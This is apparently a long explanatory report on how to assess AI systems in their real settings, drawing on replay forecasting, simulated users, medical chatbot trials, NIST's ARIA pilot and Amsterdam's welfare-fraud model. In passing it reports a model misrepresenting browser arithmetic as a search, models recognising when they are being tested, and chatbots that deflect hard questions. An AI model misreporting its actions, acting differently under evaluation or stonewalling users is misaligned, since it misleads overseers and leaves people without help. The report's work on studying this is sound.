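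The professionals also disagreed about which facts mattered, more so for drinking and other risky habits than for debt. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.15 for risky habits and 0.84 for debt. A developer who wants a chatbot to ask the right questions before giving advice therefore has a clear list of questions about debt but lacks one for risky habits.

The welfare office could repeat the exercise on a small scale. Caseworkers could write a dozen user profiles, and an experienced benefits adviser could grade a sample of answers with and without the profiles, with no instruction to raise or lower the grade for any user.

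Some developers now test for particular groups of users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* included the company's first dedicated tests against safety standards for teenagers. But age is only one of the 14 facts in the profiles above. Such standards might protect the 17-year-old with anorexia but would not cover a 19-year-old with the same illness.

### From a use case to a scenario

A profile describes the person, but an assessor also needs a task that someone in the setting would really do. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, gives a procedure for writing such tasks. The procedure starts with a six-part worksheet that covers the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad impacts, and the measures of success. "Users" includes indirect users, such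 as the applicant whose loan a bank officer is considering.

The team discussed the worksheet with 17 experts from American financial services, in meetings of about an hour each. These discussions produced six use cases: defending against cyberattacks, helping software developers, combining information on financial crime, filing reports of suspicious transactions, drafting credit memos, and supporting call-centre staff. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then expanded these into 107 scenarios in three steps, and two researchers checked every scenario. The steps might go as follows for an invented credit memo about a bakery.

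1. *Title and description.* A loan officer asks for a memo on a business that had one bad year. The researchers check that this is realistic and differs from the other scenarios.
2. *People, effects and measures.* The officer is the direct user and the baker is an indirect user. The benefit is a quicker decision. The risk is that the memo presents the bad year as normal, and the measure is how often that happens.
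3. *Narrative and objective.* The accounts explain in a footnote that a flood closed the shop for four months. The tester's objective is to see whether the memo leaves this out.

A bank could run this test on several models and compare them fairly, because each would get the same accounts and the same footnote. However, the paper reports no results from testing a model on the scenarios, and the researchers have not yet formally tested their checklist for deciding when a scenario is ready.

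The choice of experts also limits what the scenarios cover. When asked for their top use cases, the experts mostly chose ones expected to raise productivity, and all six were internal to the organisation. Customers appear only as indirect users, and none of the 17 experts took part as a customer. An office that adopts the worksheet could also ask applicants to fill one in.

A set of scenarios also can't show how often a system will fail in use. If a chatbot fails 5 of 107 scenarios, its failure rate with customers could be far above 5 percent, because one of those five might account for half of all conversations. To estimate the rate, testers need to know what people ask and how often.

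### Simulated customers

A language model can simulate a customer over many turns of conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how developers used such simulations to test customer-service agents, which are AI systems that can both talk and operate other software. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. The tests found failed attempts to use the software tools and a server missing the component needed to read the agent's commands.

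The developers did not let the agent change real records during these tests. When it tried to, the test software returned an invented reply in the right format. The tests could therefore show that the agent requested the right change, but not whether the change would go through or what else it might affect. If the welfare office's chatbot booked appointments, a test like this would miss a fault in the booking system that sometimes gave two people the same slot.

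Developers also use simulated users to look for harm to people in distress. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, includes mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. Such tests can expose dangerous replies, but they are less reliable for predicting what real people will do. In one medical experiment, covered in the next section, simulated patients were poor predictors of real users.

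### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a model on what people have already typed instead of inventing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Many of OpenAI's older tests use prompts that the company chose because earlier models had handled them badly, so the error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. The newer method has four steps.

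1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use a grader model to count the known kinds. These counts are the forecast.
4. After release, count again in the same way in real conversations, and compare.

This is close to the test against later events that the experiments on predicting harm lacked. For the model GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated their software after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

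OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the older tests.

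A harder baseline to beat was the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate than this baseline overall. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9. An assessor who expects a new version to behave much like the old one may therefore gain little from such forecasts, but she can't know in advance that her expectation is right.

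The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the software users had. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

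Replayed conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. It correctly identified almost all the traditional tests.

Replay is harder when a model acts as well as talks, because running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers had another language model simulate the responses of the files and services that a coding agent used. At first, a model asked to identify the real record in a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers supplied the original code and examples of past responses, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

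A welfare office should be careful about relying on these forecasts for its own chatbot. The main study left out conversations from business accounts and from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, as well as any with an attached file. If an applicant sent the office's chatbot a photograph of her refusal letter, the conversation would fall outside the sample both because of where it took place and because of the attachment. The method also counts bad replies rather than their effects on the people who received them, so it belongs to the capability layer even though its questions are realistic.

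Outsiders can use public conversations instead. The researchers tried 100,000 from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat replays also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result is modest, but anyone can repeat the test without OpenAI's permission.

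The office could improve the test further by replaying its own past enquiries, if it has kept them and may lawfully use them. The rarer the fault it wants to find, the more enquiries it needs. If 3,000 replayed enquiries produce no dangerous answer, a standard statistical rule shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. For an office with 10,000 enquiries a month, that would be 10 dangerous answers a month. Even a sample of a million would have only about a one in ten chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged, in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

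### When the developer cannot know the setting

The welfare office knows who its applicants are, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it without knowing whether the next user will be a benefits adviser, a novelist or a thief. Researchers disagree about how much a safety assessment can establish before release.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. For example, a phishing email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project is due and that the details are attached, which a manager might also write. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only sure way to prevent phishing emails is to stop the model from writing any emails.

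The same difficulty would arise in the welfare office. An eligible applicant and a fraudster might both ask which details a disability claim should include. The chatbot could give both the same answer, harmless in itself, and only checking their claims could distinguish the two people.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email scanners. They want assessors to measure *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. They argue that someone can always misuse a model, so red teams should stop asking whether misuse is possible and instead give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

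Their claim is narrower than their essay's title. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They exempt material that is wrong in any setting, such as child sexual abuse images. They also say it makes sense to study models when the worry is that people will rely on flawed legal or medical advice. Wrong advice is the welfare office's main worry too, so it can't use their essay as a reason to skip model tests.

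The case for model tests is strongest where a capability could do great damage in many settings. A model that can break into well-defended computer networks by itself is dangerous wherever it runs. Attackers will not disclose their plans for anyone to assess, and if the developer has let people download the model, nobody can recall it. Tests by the developer, or by outsiders it gives access to, may be the last opportunity to find out whether the model has such a capability.

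Developers do run such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that two of the GPT-5.6 models could find weaknesses in software and pieces of attacks, but could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets without help. The company therefore placed them below "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* reports that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, reached that level for cybersecurity. In early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an analysis that found little marginal risk from openly released models in the automated search for software weaknesses. That estimate predates these models and should be redone before anyone relies on it now.

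Even these tests depend on the setting, because "well-defended targets" are part of the world outside the model. If defenders improve their networks, the same model becomes less dangerous. But the tester can choose targets that represent the whole class without knowing which network an attacker will pick.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This claim is about where to put protections, not where to look for danger. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a restriction in the model can be worthwhile even when the model can't distinguish good requests from bad, as with sexual images of real people. A model can't determine whether the person has consented, but many developers block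 all nude images because they consider the loss acceptable, whereas refusing to write any emails would be a far greater loss.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether an assessor is concerned with the worst user or the typical one. If a single attacker could cause a disaster, the developer needs to know the most that the model can do, and can learn much of this without studying the places where it will be used. When the harm comes from thousands of ordinary mistakes, the assessor needs to know how often they happen and to whom, which varies from place to place. OpenAI's testing reflects this difference. In its August 2026 update, the company measured dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper limit, and everyday safety at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those.

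### Testing classes of use

A developer can test classes of use instead of relying on one test for the whole world or running a separate test for every office. The financial experts' list suggests how this could work. Almost any industry needs call-centre support and help for programmers, as Choong and colleagues point out, whereas reports of suspicious transactions mainly concern finance. A developer could test the common classes once, with a range of users and rules, and publish the scenarios with the scores.

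For the welfare office, the relevant class might be chatbots that explain an organisation's rules to the public. The developer could test whether the model follows a rulebook it has been given, tells the user when the rulebook doesn't cover a question, and responds well to confused or frightened people. The office would add details the developer can't know, such as its 30-day limit, the languages its applicants speak, and its telephone line's four o'clock closing time.

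This division of labour would save small offices a lot of work, but it could also bring back the portability error. A shop and a welfare office both explain rules to the public, so a class defined by the task alone would include both. Yet a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund loses less than an applicant who misses an appeal because of one. It would be safer to define classes by the task, the people affected and what they could lose.

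According to Choong and colleagues, nobody yet knows how similar two scenarios must be for the results of one to apply to the other. The office could make a rough check by taking 40 of the developer's scenarios, replacing the rules and profiles with local ones, and running both versions on two candidate models. If the model that does better on the developer's version does worse on the local one, the office should not use the published scores to choose between them.

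## Experiments with people using the system

Once an organisation has a working prototype, it can give the system to some people, leave others with the tools they already use, and compare how well the two groups do. This is usually the first chance to see what people type, which parts of an answer they ignore, and what they decide afterwards.

### Chatbots as medical advisers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is exhausted and constantly out of breath.

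Participants had to imagine facing the problem at home. They named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, such as treating themselves, seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or put them in a control group, whose members could use any source they liked and mostly searched the web. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table adds the control group's results from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

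| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and they were worse at naming the condition.

The two columns have different explanations. The models were excellent at naming conditions, so nearly all of that loss happened once people were involved. The models were much worse at choosing a course of action. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives their scores on this task as 64.7 percent for GPT-4o, 55.5 percent for Command R+ and 48.8 percent for Llama 3. Someone who copied the whole scenario into GPT-4o and followed its advice exactly would still have made the wrong choice about a third of the time.

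### Where the right answers were lost

According to heise online, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65 to 73 percent of the conversations. The users' score was 60 points below the models' score. Between 22 and 30 of those points were lost because the models did not name a relevant condition in the conversation. At least 30 more were lost because people did not include a relevant condition in their answer after a model had named it.

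The first loss came largely from what people typed. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, although the models also sometimes gave misleading answers. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones, which the model would probably have suggested if it had been given the missing details.

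The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two participants who were given the same symptoms, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", and it recommended rest in a dark room and a painkiller. The other wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended going to an emergency department. Bean sees this as a sign that small changes of wording matter a lot. But "suddenly" is medically important, since a sudden severe headache can mean a bleed on the brain, so the model was right to respond to it. Its mistake was not asking the first person how the headache had started. Bean thinks chatbots should ask such questions, as doctors do, because patients can't be expected to know which details matter.

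The second loss happened when people chose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, according to The Decoder, and participants adopted about 1.33 of them, of which only about a third were correct. As a rough estimate, if 65 to 73 percent of conversations contained one correct suggestion among 2.2, then 30 to 33 percent of all suggestions were correct, and choosing at random would have worked about as well as the participants' choices. If some conversations contained more than one correct suggestion, random choice would have worked better.

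The welfare office's chatbot could fail in both ways. An applicant might not mention her part-time job because she does not know that it affects her claim. Or the chatbot might list three possible reasons why the office refused her claim, including the right one, and she might spend her 30 days contesting one of the others. Giving the model more knowledge of benefit rules would not help with either problem.

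### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues compared the models' MedQA scores with the results of people using them. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and scores above 80 percent sometimes corresponded to user results below 20 percent. For each exam question, an expert selects the relevant facts and provides a list of answers that includes the right one, and the participants failed at both of these tasks.

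The researchers also tried simulated patients, which did better than the real people and did not predict where real people would fail. One likely reason is that the language model playing the patient is good at summarising a page of symptoms and recognising a correct diagnosis. A developer could instruct the model to be vague or forgetful, but would first need to learn from experiments with people how real patients are vague.

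Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, objects to the comparison with models "alone". She points out, in a comment quoted by heise online, that people with experience of language models had probably written those queries, so the 94.9 percent also reflects human skill. Her objection to the label is fair, and it suggests that the models need a competent user. It doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, which is the one that matters to a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot.

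### Newer models

All three models are now old, and OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times, whose article The Star republished, that the company's current models answer health questions significantly better and are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The participants also used the models without the instructions that a commercial chatbot adds, and none of the three was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The percentages therefore describe 2024-era models. It is harder to tell whether better models remove the two losses or only raise the score of the model by itself.

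Follow-up questions should reduce the first loss, and people seem to like them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study from Google, 130 people brought their own health questions to an AI that asks for context before it answers. They significantly preferred it to the ordinary model on helpfulness, tailoring and efficiency. But the study measured preferences, and people can prefer a conversation that leaves them with the wrong diagnosis.

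The second loss may be harder to fix. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study in which physicians handled clinical consultations, some of them with help from GPT-5.4, a much later model than GPT-4o. The assisted physicians did modestly better than the unassisted ones, but worse than the best models working alone. Transcripts showed that they often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4, even though doctors should find it easier than the public to recognise good medical advice. If they had added all of its recommendations to their answers, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did.

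Neither study repeats the Oxford experiment with current models and untrained users, so a patient today could do much better than a participant with GPT-4o. Chatbots could also have effects that nobody measured in the laboratory. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients randomly chosen to get access to a chatbot in a live service were less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice.

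In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the study's senior researcher, calls on developers to test such systems with diverse, real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials. A drug stays the same during its trial, but a chatbot's developer may replace the model before anyone publishes the results. A welfare office can partly address this by requiring notice of any model change in its contract and repeating a small trial each time. Some findings from the first trial will also still apply after the model changes. If applicants don't mention their part-time jobs this year, they probably won't next year either, so the office can have the chatbot ask.

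### Three kinds of test on one application

NIST has tried to combine experiments of this kind with tests of the model. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Testers used the applications to plan a meal, plan a trip, or learn about a television series without finding out how it ends.

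These tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. NIST (2025) tells testers that a plot twist represents private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. A recipe that ignores someone's diet represents harm from personalisation, such as bias, and an invented landmark represents a false statement made with confidence. The stand-ins let NIST run the tests on people without endangering them, but a person's disappointment at a spoiler does not show how she would react to a leak of her medical records.

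Each application went through three levels of testing. For the meal planner, they worked as follows.

- *Model testing* used a fixed list of prompts. An engineer asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then for versions suited to a vegetarian, a person with a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease.
- *Red teaming* asked people to make the application break its rules, either by including a forbidden ingredient or by withholding a recipe it should have given.
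- *Field testing* asked people to plan a meal around their own diet or preferences, continue until they had what they needed, and fill in a questionnaire.

The pilot had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Seven annotators examined 508 of the resulting dialogues for broken rules, outdated information and other faults. An annotator could not tell whether an application had broken a rule in 111 of the 741 cases where they had to judge this.

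NIST combines these judgements and the questionnaires in its *Contextual Robustness Index*, or CoRIx. "Contextual robustness" means that a system keeps working as it should across a variety of real settings and user expectations. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, set out the calculation:

1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. A tester who rates an application 6 out of 7 for helpfulness contributes a risk score of about 1.7.
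2. Summarise the answers to each question, then summarise the questions, keeping annotators and testers separate. Field testing uses the median and the other levels use the mean.
3. Average the annotators' score and the testers' score at each level. Model testing has only annotators, because nobody was using the application for a purpose of their own.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

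The pilot scored only one kind of risk, that an application would be invalid or unreliable. NIST published results for three of the applications.

| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| – annotators' view | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| – testers' view | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
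| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Results from the levels differed most for the meal planner, which did badly on the fixed prompts but pleased the people who used it. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the users missed faults that annotators saw, the model handles single scripted prompts poorly, or the prompts did not resemble what people ask when they plan meals. The scores help somewhat in choosing between these. Annotators gave the field testers' conversations a risk score of 3.56, much closer to the testers' own 2.03 than to the 6.30 for the fixed prompts. Users seem to have overlooked some faults, but most of the gap came from the difference between the scripted prompts and ordinary use. The scripted scores also rest on a small sample, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

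The trip planner shows the opposite pattern. A buyer who saw only the results from the fixed prompts would have thought it almost free of risk, but both groups of people found more problems with it.

The television guide's testers were less satisfied than the annotators. They reported no spoilers, but they found the answers incomplete and unhelpful. An application can avoid revealing anything it shouldn't by saying very little, and frustrated users are better placed to notice this than someone checking for leaks. The welfare office could have the same problem if its chatbot answered every difficult question by telling people to phone the office.

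Using the highest of the three levels' scores as the overall score is cautious, because good results at two levels can't offset a bad one at the third. But it also means the least reliable level can determine the overall score. Averaging the levels would have given the meal planner about 4.2 instead of 6.3. An assessor should therefore read the separate scores, as NIST designed the index to encourage.

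NIST warns against ranking the applications, because each performed a different task and the index does not yet include a measure of its uncertainty. With 19 field testers, that uncertainty is large. Even if all 19 had used one application without encountering a particular fault, the fault could still affect about one user in seven. NIST also wants to cover a wider range of settings, give some questions more weight than others, and match the annotators' questions to the testers'. In the pilot, it chose which questions counted towards the index only after testing, but in future it plans to choose them at the design stage. Greenberg and colleagues add that nobody has yet formally validated the index by showing that high scores go with failure in real use.

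The index also does not measure what people do after using the system. The questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but the score does not include their answers. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of such an evaluation for an AI application.

### Advice about somebody else

The participants in these experiments were getting advice for themselves, whereas a judge or a recruiter uses a system to decide about another person. If people override a fair system more often for some groups than for others, the resulting decisions could still be unfair, as the earlier courtroom example showed. Experiments can test whether people treat advice unevenly in this way.

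Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, ran an early experiment of this kind on pretrial risk. They built a tool from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released, so they knew who had later missed a hearing or been arrested again. The tool used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race. Then 554 online workers each estimated the risk posed by 25 defendants, from 0 to 100 percent. All the workers saw the defendant's race and sex, but only a randomly chosen group saw the tool's prediction. Workers earned more money for more accurate estimates.

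Because both groups judged the same defendants, Green and Chen could calculate how far the tool moved people's estimates:

influence = (estimate with tool − estimate without) / (tool's prediction − estimate without)

If people estimate a defendant's risk at 30 percent without the tool, and at 40 percent when the tool predicts 50 percent, the tool's influence is 0.5. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the tool, and 1 means that they adopted its prediction.

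When the tool recommended a higher risk estimate, its influence on the workers was 25.9 percent stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Advice that raised a white defendant's estimate by 4 points would have raised a black defendant's by about 5. The workers were also 36.4 percent more likely to estimate a higher risk than the tool did when the defendant was black. A test of the tool alone could not have revealed either pattern, because the racial differences came from how the workers responded to it.

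The tool still made the workers more accurate than they were unaided, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, although they remained less accurate than the tool. The review adds that they wrongly rated fewer defendants of either race as high risk. Whether a court should accept these improvements along with a new way for bias to enter decisions depends on the baseline and criterion it chooses, as discussed earlier. The workers could not have advised the court on this, since their opinions of the tool's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate and fair it was.

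A European Commission experiment tested professionals rather than online workers. It gave 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany recommendations on whom to hire or lend to, either from an AI designed to be fair or from one that discriminated. The staff were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one (EU Policy Lab, 2025), so an employer may not be able to rely on experienced staff to correct a biased system. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

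One remedy is to warn people about the bias when they decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or refuse parole. Each person decided unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers assigned each criminal history equally to men and women and to black and white candidates, with random names and ages, so any difference in treatment had to come from the participants.

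Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they decided alone. But the improvement over recommendations without charts was only marginal, and those recommendations were balanced by design, so much of the benefit may have come from receiving even-handed advice. The researchers generated the bias figures in the charts at random, half of them high and half low, so the charts did not describe a real model. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a warning about bias, but a recruiter using a tool that favours one group would have the harder task of working out how much to correct and for whom.

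### What volunteers do not face

Invented cases have a known right answer, which is an important advantage, but they change how people behave. A participant with an imaginary stomach ache can't say exactly where it hurts unless the scenario specifies it, so a chatbot that asks good questions may get worse answers from her than from a patient. A patient in pain, though, may be too frightened to describe anything clearly. Google's volunteers avoided this problem by asking about their own health, but then nobody could check whether the answers were right. An assessor with enough resources should do both, and a welfare office can also use its closed files, which are real cases whose correct outcome is already known.

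Experiments are also short. Green and Chen's workers typically finished in 12 minutes, which is too little time to see how people's use of a tool changes with experience. Over several months, a caseworker might learn which of a tool's recommendations to distrust, or might stop checking them altogether.

Volunteers also have no manager, and their incentives may differ from those of officials. Green and Chen paid people for accuracy, so wrongly rating a harmless defendant as dangerous cost them money. A judge who jails that defendant will probably never hear about the mistake, but one who releases a defendant who then hurts someone may read about it in the newspaper. The effect of discretion also seems to depend on the institution. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites field research in which child welfare staff narrowed an algorithm's racial gap and judges widened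 one. An office can reproduce some of its own pressures in an experiment by testing its own caseworkers with a full day's files and requiring the 20 minutes of paperwork for each recommendation they overrule.

The experiment would also need enough people. If 10 percent of applicants currently take the wrong next step after a refusal, and the office hopes the chatbot will halve that, it needs about 430 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. To detect the same improvement among applicants who read English poorly, it would need 430 of them in each group. If they make up a fifth of applicants and the office recruits at random, each group would need more than 2,000 people. Few offices will manage this, and most would do better to recruit heavily among the applicants they are most worried about.

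Harm to third parties is the hardest to reproduce in an experiment. In the medical experiment, sending an ambulance to someone with a cold and leaving someone with a brain haemorrhage at home each counted as one wrong choice. No real ambulances were sent, so nobody could count the other patients who would have waited longer for one.

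## Pilots and systems already in use

In a pilot, an AI system's decisions have real effects, such as sending out ambulances. An organisation can therefore count what happens to people who never volunteered for an experiment, but the system's mistakes can also hurt them. One of the best-documented cases is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own records.

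### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checked the application for irregularities and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to do the caseworker's initial check. Officials wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors. Because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, they also wanted to keep applicants out of debt, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

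The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and gave each application a risk score based on 15 data points. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the tool in the Algorithm Register, lists information about the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how it reached a score.

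Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in the training data. Labeling a past case "worthy of investigation" was partly a matter of opinion. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients.

The city defined the model as fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. Lighthouse Reports calculated the share wrongly flagged in each group, and three other measures, for the original model.

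| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row favours non-Dutch applicants and the others favour Dutch ones, which is the kind of conflict that Chouldechova's identity predicts. The city chose its criterion because it regarded a needless investigation as the harm and wanted to spread that burden evenly. But the criterion understated the gap among people who needed no investigation. In that group, the model flagged non-Dutch applicants 70 percent more often than Dutch ones, compared with 29 percent more often by the city's measure of wrongful flags.

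In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

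To correct the model, the data scientists *reweighted* the training data. Among past applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse for applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a suspicious application. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

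The correction covered only nationality. It widened the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong, and it also widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### The council that said no

The city had also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented the plan in late 2021. In response to the council's criticism, they cut the number of variables and dropped age, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop altogether. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council thought the tool would affect citizens' fundamental rights without adding much value. Only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and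 the council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data to find them.

The council could only advise, and the project went ahead after the city's data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot in the month it was due to start. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that a model balanced by nationality could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

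### What happened in live use

The pilot ran from April to August 2023. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Staff used a checklist to decide whether to send a flagged application to investigators. Applicants could opt out of the scoring and none did, although people who urgently need money may not feel free to refuse anything on the form.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before, while the share that found a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the score needed to flag an applicant too low. Raising it would have reduced investigations, but the bias had no equally obvious remedy.

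The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months for comparison, which makes it hard to say who is right about performance.

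Sample size may partly explain the disagreement about bias. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women. A 22 percent gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one in seven pilots. Lighthouse Reports also had to rely on the city to run its tests, because privacy law prevented it from seeing individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The evidence that the bias reversed is therefore weaker than the evidence that the city failed to rule out bias.

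In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot for that reason, and the city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the assessment work?

Amsterdam set out what the model had to achieve and tested it on real applications. When the model fell short, the city stopped before the system could affect tens of thousands of people, whereas many governments have kept worse systems for years.

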